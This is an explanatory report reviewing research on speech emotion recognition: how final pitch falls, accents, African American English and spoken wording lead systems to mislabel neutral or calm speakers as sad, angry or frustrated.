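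Bänziger and Scherer analyzed 144 recordings by nine German-speaking actors. The actors spoke two meaningless sentences, so grammar could not determine the melody. They expressed anger, fear, joy and sadness, each in a calmer and a more aroused form. The researchers marked up to ten points on each pitch contour and compared them with the speaker's average pitch across 112 recordings.

The most common pitch pattern across the whole set was two peaks followed by a final fall. Emotion had little effect on this shape, which varied more with the speaker and the sentence. Emotion mainly changed the overall level and range of pitch, which both rose with arousal.

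After Bänziger and Scherer adjusted for each recording's average pitch, emotion still had some effect on the final pitch, but not in the direction the link with sadness would predict. Hot anger ended relatively lower than either form of sadness, and its final fall was steeper than that of calm joy, anxious fear or quiet sadness. Bänziger and Scherer warn that their numbers are small, and they could measure the final pitch in only 7 of the 18 recordings of quiet sadness. They also had no neutral recordings, so their results can't show how sad and neutral endings compare.

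An earlier experiment shows that the same final pitch movement can give different impressions on different types of question. In *Vocal cues to speaker affect* (Scherer, Ladd and Silverman, 1984), students listened to 66 questions that German welfare officials had asked actors in simulated interviews, and marked adjectives that described the speaker's tone, such as "polite", "impatient" or "aggressive". Yes/no questions that ended in a fall sounded challenging, but falling questions with a word like "when" did not. Listeners rated the usual combinations, a fall on "when" questions and a rise on yes/no questions, as more polite and agreeable than the unusual ones.

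The ending had no detectable effect on how aroused the speaker sounded. Variation in pitch accounted for 24% of the differences in those ratings and average pitch for another 6.5%. None of the adjectives meant "sad", and the recordings contained no statements like Paul's, so the experiment can't show whether a falling statement sounds sad. But it shows that listeners interpret an ending together with the grammar. Similarly, Zhang and Li note that emotion and sentence type shape the same pitch contour in Mandarin, and listeners can have trouble telling the two apart.

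The closest match to Paul's voice is in a study by Uldall (1964), which Bänziger and Scherer describe. She applied 16 artificial pitch contours to five sentences. One contour stayed low and drifted down only slightly. When it was applied to a statement, listeners rated it unpleasant, authoritative and weak in emotional intensity. Unpleasantness and weak intensity are close to where sadness lies on the scales of valence and arousal, though few people would call a sad voice authoritative. Since the contour was nearly flat throughout, the ratings suggest that the overall pitch pattern matters more than a drop at the end.

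Pitch contours carry some emotional information without the words. Bänziger and Scherer also describe an experiment by Lieberman and Michaels (1962), who copied the pitch contours of recordings in eight "emotional modes", including bored and fearful ones, onto a single unchanging vowel. Listeners identified the mode correctly 44% of the time, compared with 85% for the original recordings. When the researchers smoothed out the finer pitch movements, accuracy fell to 25%, still twice the rate expected from guessing.

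### How software could give the ending too much weight

Engineers have debated whether to describe pitch to software with simple summaries, such as the average and range, or with its shape over time. Busso, Lee and Narayanan (2009) studied this question in *Analysis of Emotionally Salient Aspects of Fundamental Frequency for Emotion Detection* because systems commonly used pitch even though it wasn't clear which aspects of the pitch contour conveyed emotion. Arias (2013) later used a statistical method that breaks each contour into a few basic shapes. This improved the detection of emotional speech by up to 17.6% on EMO-DB, a collection of acted German, and by 6.9% on SEMAINE, a collection of conversations. Shape seems to help, but these experiments used the whole contour and don't show how much the ending contributed.

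The usual averaging step can give the ending more influence in a short clip than in a long one. If the average covers T vectors and the final syllable takes up k of them, the syllable's share is k/T. If "-day" lasts 0.3 seconds, it fills 15 of the 75 vectors in Paul's clip, or 20% of the average. In a nine-second clip, the same syllable would fill 15 of 450 vectors, or about 3%. These shares are approximate because each vector also holds information about the rest of the clip.

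Some systems replace the plain average with a weighted average that favors the vectors they have learned to treat as informative, which could raise or lower the influence of the ending. Arias (2014) suggests weighting each moment of a recording by how emotional it is, instead of judging the sentence as a unit. Such weighting would help Paul if the system had learned to ignore normal endings, but hurt him if it treated a low final pitch as emotional.

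Where the software cuts the recording also matters. MSP-Podcast cuts long stretches of speech at pauses, so most of its clips probably end where a speaker would naturally lower or raise the pitch. Both neutral and sad training clips would contain these endings, and a network trained on them could learn to give a final fall in pitch very little weight.

An app that cuts audio into pieces of fixed length breaks that pattern. Suppose Paul's pitch falls steadily from 110 Hz to 80 Hz over a sentence, averaging 95 Hz. If the app analyzes the last half-second separately, the average pitch of that piece is 85 Hz, which is 1.9 semitones lower than the full sentence. That is nearly five times the gap between sad and neutral speech that Geng and colleagues estimated. The piece would also be too short to show that the low pitch is the end of an ordinary statement.

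No classifier test found for this report isolates sentence-final pitch, but two come close. Wang and colleagues removed the slope of pitch within vowels from VowelPrompt's descriptions, which lowered performance by only 0.4 points on IEMOCAP and 0.3 on MELD. However, they removed it from every vowel in the sentence, and it describes only the pitch movement inside each vowel. Lameris and colleagues tested voices that turn creaky toward the end of a sentence, but they held the pitch constant.

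A proper test would take neutral statements, change only the final pitch to a fall, a level stretch or a rise, and count the "sad" labels for each version. The methods in *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (2026) could make these changes, since they make a synthetic voice end a sentence more like a question or a statement. To check the results, the researchers trained a small classifier to tell rising endings from falling ones, using vectors from HuBERT, which some emotion systems also use. They also adjusted each pitch contour for the average and spread of that voice's pitch, so that a low voice would not count as a falling one.

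## Accent, dialect and language

A speaker's accent can affect emotion recognition software in several ways that people often discuss as one problem. The software may make more mistakes of every kind on some accents, score some accents as less pleasant than others, or label neutral speakers with some accents as sad. Evidence for any one of these effects is weak evidence for the others.

Suppose Jiwoo, another invented speaker, grew up in Korea and reads Paul's sentence about Thursday in a neutral voice. The app makes the neutral-to-sad error that Paul complains about only if it labels her sad. Labeling her happy would be a different mistake. If it scores her valence at 3.6 where an American would have scored 4, it has marked her down slightly but may still label her neutral.

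Researchers have plenty of evidence that accents make transcription less accurate, but only a little on how they affect the accuracy of emotion recognition. One careful study has examined valence, and there is almost no evidence on whether accents cause speakers to be mislabeled as sad.

### Lower accuracy

*CO-VADA* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce speaker bias in emotion recognition, lists studies in which transcription software made more errors on Scottish English, other non-American accents and African American English. For emotion recognition, it lists a gap between women and men but none between accents. The fairness survey by Lin and colleagues also uses gender in its worked example of evaluating emotion software.

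Tabassum, Tabassum and colleagues (2023) tested accents directly in *Exploring the English Accent-independent Features for Speech Emotion Recognition*. They used a separate set of acted speech for each of four accents: RAVDESS for American English, SAVEE for British, TESS for Canadian and BESS for Bengali. They measured 81 hand-made features in every clip and trained a support vector machine, an older and simpler classifier than a neural network, to choose among six emotions. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

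They ran men and women separately. In the main tests they trained the classifier on two accents and tested it on a third.

| Test speakers | Trained on the same accent | Trained on two other accents | Two other accents, 30 selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali women | 96% | 32% | 63% |
| Canadian women | 99.5% | 17% | 64% |
| American women | 53% | 18% | 35% |
| Bengali men | 79% | 26% | 60% |
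| British men | 66% | 14% | 45% |
| American men | 50% | 9% | 32% |

Accuracy fell sharply whenever the accent was new to the model. But each accent came from a separate collection of recordings, with different actors, microphones and rooms, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop was due to accent.

Recording differences seem to have contributed to the lowest scores. If an accent only made emotions harder to classify, accuracy should fall toward 17%. A score of 9% means the classifier put clips in the wrong category fairly consistently. That could happen if one collection were quieter than the others, since many of the 81 features measure intensity, or if its few actors had unusually high or low voices.

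The American clips were also difficult for a classifier trained on American clips, so their low scores in the other columns don't indicate a problem with American accents. Tabassum and colleagues attribute the difficulty to some RAVDESS actors who spoke quickly. They report no measurements of speaking rate, so their explanation adds little to the limited evidence on fast speech.

The last column shows the results when they kept only 30 features, mostly measures of pitch, intensity and the overall shape of the spectrum. The improvement is probably overstated, because they chose the features by their performance in these same cross-accent tests. The features that transferred best between accents include average pitch, which overlaps heavily between neutral and sad speech. Better accuracy across accents might therefore do little to reduce the neutral-to-sad error, and Tabassum and colleagues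 don't report results for each emotion.

### Lower valence: the speech embedding association test

The best evidence on valence comes from Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues (2023). *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases* studies pre-trained speech models before anyone had adapted them to recognize emotion. Its method, the speech embedding association test, is based on the implicit association test in psychology, which infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words, pictures or sounds. An embedding is the vector a model produces for a recording.

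The test needs four sets of recordings. Sets X and Y contain the two groups being compared, 59 English speakers born in the United States and 59 Korean speakers born in Korea. All of them read the same English paragraph for the Speech Accent Archive, a public collection.

The other two sets contain pleasant and unpleasant speech. Six actors had read emotionally neutral sentences in happy, sad, angry and calm voices, and ten listeners had rated the valence of each recording. Slaughter and colleagues took each actor's ten highest-rated recordings for the pleasant set, A, and the ten lowest-rated for the unpleasant set, B, so each set has 60 recordings.

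Next, they turned each recording into a single vector. Each layer of the model produces a sequence of vectors, so they averaged each sequence over time and then added the averages together.

They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The association score for one speaker's vector w is:

s(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

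A positive score means that the model places this speaker closer to the pleasant clips than to the unpleasant ones. The last step compares the two groups:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Jiwoo's recording has an average similarity of 0.71 to the pleasant clips and 0.73 to the unpleasant ones. Her score is −0.02. An American speaker with similarities of 0.74 and 0.73 scores +0.01. If these two were typical of their groups and the standard deviation were 0.05, d would be 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

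The value of d depends only on the gap between the groups. If the American scored −0.01 and Jiwoo −0.04, d would still be 0.6, although the model would place both closer to the unpleasant clips.

Slaughter and colleagues ran the test on 16 models from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper families. In 15 of them, d was positive, meaning that the American speakers were closer to pleasant speech than the Korean speakers were. If the models were independent and each equally likely to lean either way, at least 15 of the 16 would favor the Americans about once in 3,900 attempts. But they aren't independent, because all nine models outside the Whisper family learned at least partly from the same source of volunteer-read audiobooks, and all 16 processed the same 118 speakers.

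The researchers matched the groups on age and gender, and all speakers read the same paragraph, but their pace and pausing could still differ. People usually read more slowly in a second language, and the models may have responded to the slower pace as much as to the accent itself.

### How far the valence result extends

Two further comparisons gave weaker or opposite results.

| Groups compared | Recordings per group | Speakers per group | Result |
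|---|---|---|---|
| American and Korean, full paragraph | 59 | 59 | 15 of 16 models placed Americans closer to pleasant speech |
| American and Korean, short phrases | 8 | 1 | The average across models reversed |
| British and Spanish, short phrases | 32 | 1 | 10 of 16 models placed the British speaker closer to pleasant speech |

Slaughter and colleagues reasonably suggest that the short phrases gave unreliable results because each accent had only one speaker and few recordings. They estimated that the standard error of d, its typical random error, averaged 0.33 with ten recordings per group and 0.12 with 60. In addition, 16 coin flips would produce 10 or more heads about 23% of the time.

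The reversal also complicates the claim that the models share human accent bias. An earlier team had played the same recordings of those eight phrases to American listeners, who showed an implicit preference for the American speaker. These are the only clips on which people and models can be compared directly, and the models' average bias went the other way. The claim therefore rests on the longer recordings, which no listeners judged.

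The results also depend on how the vectors are combined over time and across layers. Slaughter and colleagues tried 30 methods. The share of all their tests that matched human bias ranged from 47% to 92%, and it was above half for all but one method.

They then added a small network to each of the 16 pre-trained models and trained it to predict valence from the actors' 1,800 clips, to test whether the pattern persisted in emotion recognition. On average, these systems predicted higher valence for the American speakers than for the Korean ones. In 66 of all 96 comparisons (69%), the group that a model placed closer to pleasant speech also received higher predicted valence, compared with about 48 expected by chance.

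That figure covers more than accent. The 96 cases are six comparisons for each of 16 models. One comparison involves accent, and the other five involve race, gender, age, disability and synthetic voices.

The training speech is the biggest limit on the result. All the examples of pleasant and unpleasant speech came from six white American actors aged 19 to 21, and the listeners who rated them were aged 19 to 28. The valence predictor had no training examples from speakers who sound unlike those six. A system trained on thousands of podcast speakers might give quite different results for Jiwoo.

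Low valence also doesn't distinguish sadness from anger. The actors performed both, so the unpleasant set can contain either. Slaughter and colleagues mention two possible harms but measured neither: translation software that makes one group sound angrier, and mental-health software that labels one group sad more often.

When valence is low, the label depends on arousal. Suppose an accent lowers Jiwoo's valence score by 0.8 points on the seven-point scale, from 4 to 3.2. If she speaks as quietly and evenly as Paul, with an arousal score of 2.5, she is close to "sad". If she speaks in a lively way, with an arousal score of 5, the same drop moves her toward "angry". A valence bias could therefore cause false "sad" labels mainly among people who already sound calm.

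### Sad labels across 31 accents

*Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models* (Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a test of sadness by accent. It covers 11 systems, all trained on MSP-Podcast, each with a version that classified speech as anger, happiness, neutral or sadness. The accent test used five women and five men for each of 31 accents, including native English, from the same archive that Slaughter and colleagues used.

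These recordings had no emotion labels, so Derington and colleagues couldn't count errors. Instead they compared the predictions for each accent with those for the whole sample, using a criterion called statistical parity. Everyone in the archive reads the same paragraph, so if a system labels a much larger share of speakers sad in one accent than in the whole sample, the accent may be responsible.

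A system passed if each emotion's share within an accent was within 22.5 percentage points of its share in the whole sample. This limit is generous, since a system that labeled 10% of the whole sample sad could label 32% of Korean speakers sad and still pass. For valence, an accent's average could be off by 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.45 points on the seven-point scale.

The limit is wide because the samples are small. Derington and colleagues simulated systems that pick one of the four emotions at random, with about 60 clips per accent, and used the largest gap that appeared by luck in 1,000 runs. With 60 clips and a true share of 25%, the standard error is:

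√(0.25 × 0.75 / 60) = 0.056

The limit of 0.225 is about four times the standard error. But if only 5% of read speech is labeled "sad", the standard error falls to 0.028, and the limit is eight times as large. The test is therefore least sensitive to uncommon labels, and "sad" should be uncommon when people read a neutral paragraph.

Every system passed at least 88% of the fairness tests, whether it predicted categories, arousal, valence or dominance. That figure combines tests on accent, language, pitch, gender and the emotional content of words. If these five kinds of test count equally, as the paper's description of its averages suggests, a system could fail 60% of its accent tests, pass all the others and still score 88%. The published summary has no separate figure for accents or for sadness.

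A system that detects very little can also pass easily, and one that labeled every clip neutral would pass the accent test perfectly. The two systems with the lowest average recall (44% and 46%, where guessing gives 25%) passed about 99% of the fairness tests for emotion categories, more than any other system. Derington and colleagues warn against treating a pass as proof of fairness.

That warning matters for flat voices. One of the 11 systems, the WavLM model from the 2024 contest, is apparently the Odyssey baseline that labeled most of the read sentences in the Speech Accessibility Project sad. It passed 90% of the fairness tests for emotion categories, but none of those tests involved atypical speech. Derington and colleagues also found that the version predicting arousal generally gave scores that were too low. If the version that picks categories has the same tendency, it could be more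 likely to label neutral speakers "sad", whatever their accent.

Studies from 2026 of accent bias in speech language models measured the scores the models gave speakers and how helpful the models' replies were, but not which emotions the models reported.

### Why accent is hard to isolate

Lameris and colleagues could isolate the effects of creaky and breathy voices because their software changed the voice quality and kept everything else the same. This is harder for accents because current speech generators often can't produce the accent a researcher requests.

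*Beyond Controllability* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven open-source systems could produce six regional accents of English, using a classifier to identify the accents. All seven produced North American English reliably, with the classifier recognizing at least 74% of clips. For Australian and New Zealand, South African and South Asian accents, at least four of the seven systems scored below the 17% expected from guessing, and six did for Germanic accents.

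The paper also reports F1 scores by region, which measure how well the classifier identified the accent of real recordings, not their emotion. The scores range from 0.825 for British English to 0.918 for South Asian English.

These scores still matter for emotion software. The classifier is built on WavLM and Whisper, two networks also used as the base for emotion systems, and its builders adjusted less than 1% of WavLM's parameters. The networks evidently carry enough information to tell accents apart, so an emotion classifier built on them could learn to associate an accent with an emotion if the two occurred together in its training data. Some of the accuracy may reflect recording conditions, however. More than half of the Germanic training clips came from European Parliament recordings, so the classifier could partly have learned that room's acoustics.

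Lin, Dong and colleagues also asked speech generators for angry, happy, neutral and sad voices, and checked the output with a version of Emotion2Vec. The classifier labeled 47% to 54% of the clips from one generator, Parler-TTS Mini, as sad, whichever emotion they had requested. They used no human listeners, so it is unclear whether the synthetic voice sounds sad or the classifier misreads it. Researchers testing synthetic accents would have to measure how often software labels the same generator's American voice sad before attributing sad labels to the accent.

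### From one language to another

Han and colleagues found that German and Chinese systems lost much of their accuracy when tested on a new language, but a change of accent within English is a smaller change than that.

Derington and colleagues applied a stricter version of their parity test to languages, using 2,000 Common Voice clips each of German, English, Spanish, French, Italian and Mandarin. Each emotion's share could differ from the overall figure by at most 10 percentage points. The system that failed the most fairness tests, data2vec, did especially badly on the language tests. It had been pre-trained on about 1,000 hours of speech, all of it in English.

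Two systems pre-trained on 23 and 128 languages passed about 95% of the fairness tests, but so did a small HuBERT model trained only on English, so these results don't show that training on more languages solves the problem. The language test also has no emotion labels, and the volunteers read different sentences in each language. If a system labels more Italian clips sad than German ones, it may be misjudging the Italian speakers or responding to what they read.

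### False anger on African American English

Errors linked to dialect don't always lean toward sadness. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, using written tweets from the Los Angeles area rather than speech.

Researchers scored 2.7 million tweets for features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), such as "be" for a habitual action, and had people label 875 of them for emotion. Half of the 875 contained many AAVE features, and the reference labels for that half came only from Black annotators fluent in AAVE, because outsiders may misread the tone.

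SpanEmo, a popular text model, wrongly labeled as angry 25% of tweets with few features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and 60% of tweets with many. The other three of the four best models were also more than twice as likely to make this mistake on AAVE. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, was 2.8 times as likely.

Swearing explains some of the gap. Labels from the models and from annotators who didn't speak AAVE tracked profanity more closely than labels from fluent annotators did. In AAVE, as in much informal English, a swear word can just add emphasis. Dorn and colleagues note that "You're a fool" may sound like an insult to white readers and like banter within a Black community. For most emotions, the models agreed more closely with the annotators who didn't speak AAVE than with the fluent ones, as one would expect if the models' training labels came mostly from people who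 don't speak it.

The exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the difference. The researchers counted anger as present whenever SpanEmo gave it a score of 0.05 or more, a very low threshold that probably produced false positives in both kinds of tweet. Only three annotators were fluent in AAVE, and about a quarter of the tweets with many dialect features had a label from only one of them. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014.

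The models tended to miss sadness, which is the opposite of the mistake that affects Paul. SpanEmo missed sadness 3.1 times as often in tweets with many AAVE features as in the others, and the remaining models missed it 1.3 to 1.5 times as often. The annotators of those tweets also disagreed most about sadness, which accounted for 26 of the 47 cases in which one saw a strong emotion and another saw none.

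In related work on speech, Slaughter and colleagues ran their association test on interviews with African American and white American speakers, and 14 of the 16 models placed the white speakers closer to pleasant speech. Wording doesn't seem to explain the result. Five text-analysis tools rated how positive or negative the transcripts were, and only one of the 16 resulting scores differed reliably between the groups. That score was more positive for the African American speakers.

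However, the two groups came from separate collections, so differences in microphones and rooms could have contributed, as they could in the accent experiment by Tabassum and colleagues. Because this test measures valence, it can't show whether a finished system would label the African American speakers angry or sad.

The tweet results could carry over directly to voice apps, because many emotion systems transcribe speech and pass the words to a text model. Such a system could label a speaker of AAVE as angry based on the words alone, even if their voice is calm.

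## When words are taken for tone of voice

The networks inside most current emotion systems pick up words as well as sound. Talking about something unpleasant can therefore lower a speaker's valence score, even if the voice is neutral.

### How speech models came to use the words

Software that worked from the voice alone used to be poor at predicting valence. Wagner and colleagues found that pre-trained speech models did much better on valence, but about the same as an older network on arousal. To find out why, they had a speech synthesizer read aloud transcripts of some of their podcast test clips, which kept the words but discarded the speakers' tone of voice. The models that predicted valence best on the real clips also did best on the synthetic ones, so the words accounted for much of their success.

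The models learned to use the spoken words when they were trained on the emotion labels. When the researchers left the pre-trained layers unchanged and trained only the final ones, the valence predictions for the synthetic clips had almost no correlation with the labels. Adding an automatic transcript as a second input didn't help the two best models, presumably because they were already extracting the useful words from the sound.

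In *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* (2022), Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues, several of them from the same group of researchers, synthesized sentences in a neutral tone and varied how positive or negative the text was. Predicted valence changed strongly with positive and negative wording and with negation (as in "good" and "not good"). Words that only strengthen or weaken a statement, such as "very" or "slightly", had no such effect. None of these changes affected predicted arousal.

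If someone like Paul describes an unpleasant event in his usual voice, the words can lower his valence score while his arousal score stays low. Systems classify low scores on both scales as sadness, so they may label him sad. The experiment measured valence, not "sad" labels, so this last step is an inference.

The people who rate podcast clips hear the words as well as the voice, so a system trained to predict their ratings should use both. Using the words becomes a problem when a company presents the result as a reading of the user's tone of voice, or when someone mentions bad news without being upset about it.

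### "I missed the train again"

Suppose Paul says "I missed the train again" in his usual low, flat voice. The words describe an unwelcome event, but "again" suggests annoyance or resignation at least as much as sadness. The app may label him sad, although neither his words nor his voice is good evidence of sadness.

The context could settle the question, but the clip doesn't include it. Paul may be explaining to a colleague why he will be ten minutes late, or he may have just missed his uncle's funeral. The table shows what happens if the system labels this sentence as sad based only on the words.

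| What Paul says, in the same flat voice | Situation | How he feels | Label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I missed the train again" | Ten minutes late for work | Neutral | Sad | No |
| "I missed the train again" | Missed a funeral | Sad | Sad | Yes |
| "The meeting has moved to Thursday" | Back at work after the funeral | Sad | Neutral | No |

The second label is correct, but the system would have given it even if Paul had been cheerful, and it missed his sadness when he talked about something else. If 100 people say the sentence and 20 of them are sad, a system that uses only the words must give all 100 the same label, so it will be wrong about either the 20 or the 80.

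Ordinary accuracy tests don't show whether a system relies on the words or the voice, because sad words and sad voices usually occur together in the test clips. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested speech language models on recordings in which the words and the voice expressed the same emotion. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the emotion in 38.8% of cases from the transcript alone and in 37.6% from the audio alone. To tell which one a system relies on, researchers need recordings in which the words and the voice express different emotions.

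### Setting words against tone

For *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025), Corrêa, Lima and colleagues had a language model write 104 sentences that were angry, happy, sad or neutral. Some of the emotional sentences named the emotion ("I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!"), and others only implied it ("I can't stop smiling after our date last night"). Three speech generators then read each sentence in all four tones, copying each tone from about 30 seconds of a real speaker's emotional recordings. In three-quarters of the resulting 1,248 clips, the words and tone did not match.

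The researchers gave the clips to four speech language models and asked them to label each clip with one of the four emotions. They instructed the models to use only tone of voice and added "Ignore word meaning; do not transcribe." For comparison, they ran the same clips through a conventional emotion classifier they had trained on acted speech. The table shows results averaged over the three speech generators.

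| System | Emotion named: matched the voice | Emotion named: matched the words | Emotion implied: matched the voice | Emotion implied: matched the words | Neutral sentences labeled neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 26% | 96% | 28% | 90% | 9% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 27% | 97% | 33% | 77% | 82% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 26% | 98% | 30% | 73% | 9% |
| SALMONN | 28% | 84% | 28% | 25% | 84% |
| Conventional classifier | 50% | 30% | 49% | 32% | 6% |

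The words and the voice express the same emotion in a quarter of the clips, so a model that followed the words perfectly would still match the voice that often. The four speech language models came very close to this pattern when a sentence named its emotion, even though they were told to ignore the words. Across all their answers, the labels were strongly associated with the emotion of the words (0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1) and barely associated with the emotion of the voice (0.08).

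Forty listeners recognized the intended tone in 71% of the real recordings, but in only 62%, 58% and 39% of the clips from the three generators. Unclear tone in the clips explains some of the models' trouble with the voice, but not why they followed the words so closely.

When words and tone conflicted, the models tended to answer "angry" or "happy" and to overlook "sad". Corrêa and colleagues suggest this is because anger and happiness change the voice more than sadness does. Overlooking sadness is the opposite of the error that affects Paul. But the paper breaks these results down by the emotion in the voice, not the words, so they don't show how often a neutral voice reading sad words was labeled "sad".

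One result does imply false sadness. For sentences that named an emotion, Audio Flamingo 3 followed the words in 100% of the clips from one generator. Some of those clips contained the word "sad" in a neutral tone, so the model must have labeled all of them sad. However, listeners recognized that generator's tones only 39% of the time, so some of the "neutral" clips may not have sounded neutral.

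Even when the wording was neutral, DeSTA2 and Qwen2-Audio labeled only 9% of the sentences neutral, and the conventional classifier only 6%. A quarter of those clips also had a neutral tone, so the classifier mislabeled at least three in four of the clips with both neutral words and neutral tone. The published totals don't show how many of these it labeled sad.

Many speech language models may follow the words partly because of how they receive audio. They convert the recording into tokens, short codes that a language model can process like text. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *PROSODYLM*, note that many of these coding schemes are designed to preserve meaning and may lose much of the prosody. Their own model instead receives a transcript plus explicit codes for the pitch, length and loudness of each word. They report that it learned to recognize emotion from about 30,000 hours of audiobooks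 without any emotion labels, while models trained on ordinary speech tokens learned little about prosody.

### Frustrated words in a calm voice

The models in the 2025 test are now old, but newer ones have a similar weakness. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) studied frustration using 353 spoken tasks on general knowledge, science, mathematics and following instructions. For each task, a language model wrote a neutral script and an impatient one that asked for the same thing. A speech generator read each script twice in the same synthetic voice, once calmly and once with frustration, which gave four clips per task.

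The researchers told eight speech language models to ignore the content and label the vocal tone "neutral" or "frustrated". Ten human raters also judged the tone of 15-second excerpts from 50 of the tasks, using the same two labels. The table shows how often the raters and four of the models labeled these excerpts "frustrated".

| Who or what labeled the excerpts | Neutral words, calm voice | Neutral words, frustrated voice | Frustrated words, calm voice | Frustrated words, frustrated voice |
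|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 25% | 56% | 38% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 0% | 62% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0% | 0% | 58% | 64% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0% | 0% | 58% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0% | 0% | 42% | 48% |

People responded mainly to the voice, while the models responded mainly to the words. On the full clips, the eight models labeled the calm voice frustrated 40% to 75% of the time when the words were frustrated. In 142 of the 353 tasks, all six proprietary models labeled the calm voice neutral when it read the neutral script and frustrated when it read the impatient one. One impatient script asked for a document in four sections and ended, "Don't skip that format or I'll have to repeat myself."

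The calm readings of impatient scripts may have contained a little real irritation, since speech generators can adjust their delivery to the text. Human raters, who were also supposed to ignore the words, answered "frustrated" 13 percentage points more often for these clips than for the neutral scripts. For the models, the increase was 42 to 60 points. A separate emotion classifier labeled 305 of the 353 calm readings neutral when the script was neutral and 298 when it was impatient, so the sound changed very little.

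The models can use the voice when the emotion in it is strong. Seven of the eight answered "frustrated" for 73% to 100% of clips in which actors spoke neutral sentences with intense anger, and none of the eight gave that answer for the actors' neutral clips. Milder frustration was also detectable inside the two models whose internal workings the researchers could examine. They trained simple classifiers on each model's internal vectors to tell the frustrated reading of a neutral script from the calm one. Accuracy was 67% and 69% in the middle of the audio-processing part, but only 61% and 54% at the point where the model produces its answer, compared with 50% for guessing.

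MiMo-Audio, the model that fell to 54%, receives speech as tokens. Accuracy had already dropped from 69% to 55% by the time the sound became tokens, which fits Qian and colleagues' explanation.

For some models, a frustrated voice made a difference when the words were frustrated too. On the full clips, it raised MiMo-V2.6-Pro's rate of "frustrated" labels from 60% to 66%, compared with 0.8% to 1.6% when the words were neutral. In these tests, a calm voice did little to cancel the effect of the words. If sadness works the same way, Paul's neutral voice wouldn't do much to keep a model from labeling him sad when he talks about missing a train.

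Luo and colleagues also tested whether the frustrated voice changed the models' accuracy on the tasks. It had no reliable effect on seven of the eight models. The eighth, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, was 7.7 percentage points more accurate when a neutral question came in a frustrated voice. The frustrated voice changed its answer from wrong to right on 36 tasks and from right to wrong on 13, yet the model labeled that voice frustrated less than 2% of the time. A voice can therefore affect a model's behavior even if the model doesn't report any emotion in it.

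One check in the study, which was not designed to measure sadness, included "sad" in a list of five emotions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro used the list to label calm and frustrated readings of 100 neutrally worded tasks, and neither chose "sad" in any of their 400 answers. That is encouraging for people who say neutral things in a calm voice. But the voices came from a commercial speech generator, and the researchers didn't use this list with the impatient scripts or with anything sad.

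### When tone should change what an assistant does

Some systems use tone to decide what to do next without showing the user an emotion label. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 480 simulated conversations in which an assistant helps a user choose among 11 options, such as flights. To find the best option, the assistant has to discover three needs that the user's opening request leaves out.

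Each conversation has two matched versions. In one, the user states an objection, such as "That could work, though I'd prefer to travel during the day." In the other, the user says only "That could work..." in a hesitant voice. An assistant that takes the hesitation into account should ask another question before settling on the flight.

The researchers gave two older speech language models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio, different kinds of information about the user's replies. The table shows how often they ended with the best option, averaged over the two models.

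| Information about each reply | Objection only in the voice | Objection in the words |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 14.3% | 52.3% |
| Audio | 15.9% | 51.7% |
| Transcript and audio | 15.1% | 49.8% |
| Transcript and the model's own written judgment of the audio | 39.6% | 51.1% |
| Transcript and the correct answer on whether the user was satisfied | 40.5% | 50.0% |

Adding audio to the transcript barely helped, even when the only sign of an objection was in the user's voice. The models did much better when they first wrote down whether the user sounded satisfied and then used that note to choose the next step. In a separate test on 100 clips, Qwen2.5-Omni judged satisfaction correctly 85% of the time, compared with 92% for human listeners, so it could detect the hesitation but made little use of it.

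Some of the improvement may come from the extra step of writing a note and not from the sound. Liu and colleagues didn't test the models writing the same note from the transcript alone, so they can't separate the two effects.

Qwen2.5-Omni also misread 14% of the satisfied clips as unsatisfied, an error similar to hearing sadness in neutral speech. The benchmark penalizes that mistake only lightly. In one experiment with five text-only models, the researchers told the assistant after every reply that the user was dissatisfied, whether or not it was true. Success rose from 35% to 53% because the assistants stopped settling on a choice too early, while accurate information raised it to 68%. The test scores only the final choice, within a limit of 20 turns, so unnecessary questions have little effect on the score. A real user who is repeatedly asked "Is something bothering you?" might judge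 the assistant more harshly.

### Neutral speakers labeled sad

None of these studies set out to measure false sadness specifically, but one by Chen and colleagues shows how often models labeled neutral recordings of human actors as sad. Chen and colleagues gave models acted recordings of neutrally worded sentences, such as "Kids are talking by the door", and a list of eight emotions. The table shows the results for four of the models when given only the audio.

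| Model | Neutral labeled sad | Calm labeled sad | Sad labeled neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 26% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11% | 25% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 5% | 0% | 55% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 4% | 0% | 75% |

When Gemini 2.5 Pro read only the transcripts, it labeled 98% of the sentences from the neutral recordings neutral and 1% sad, so the words can't be responsible for the false "sad" labels here. The errors must come from how the models process the sound, or from neutral performances that sounded a little sad.

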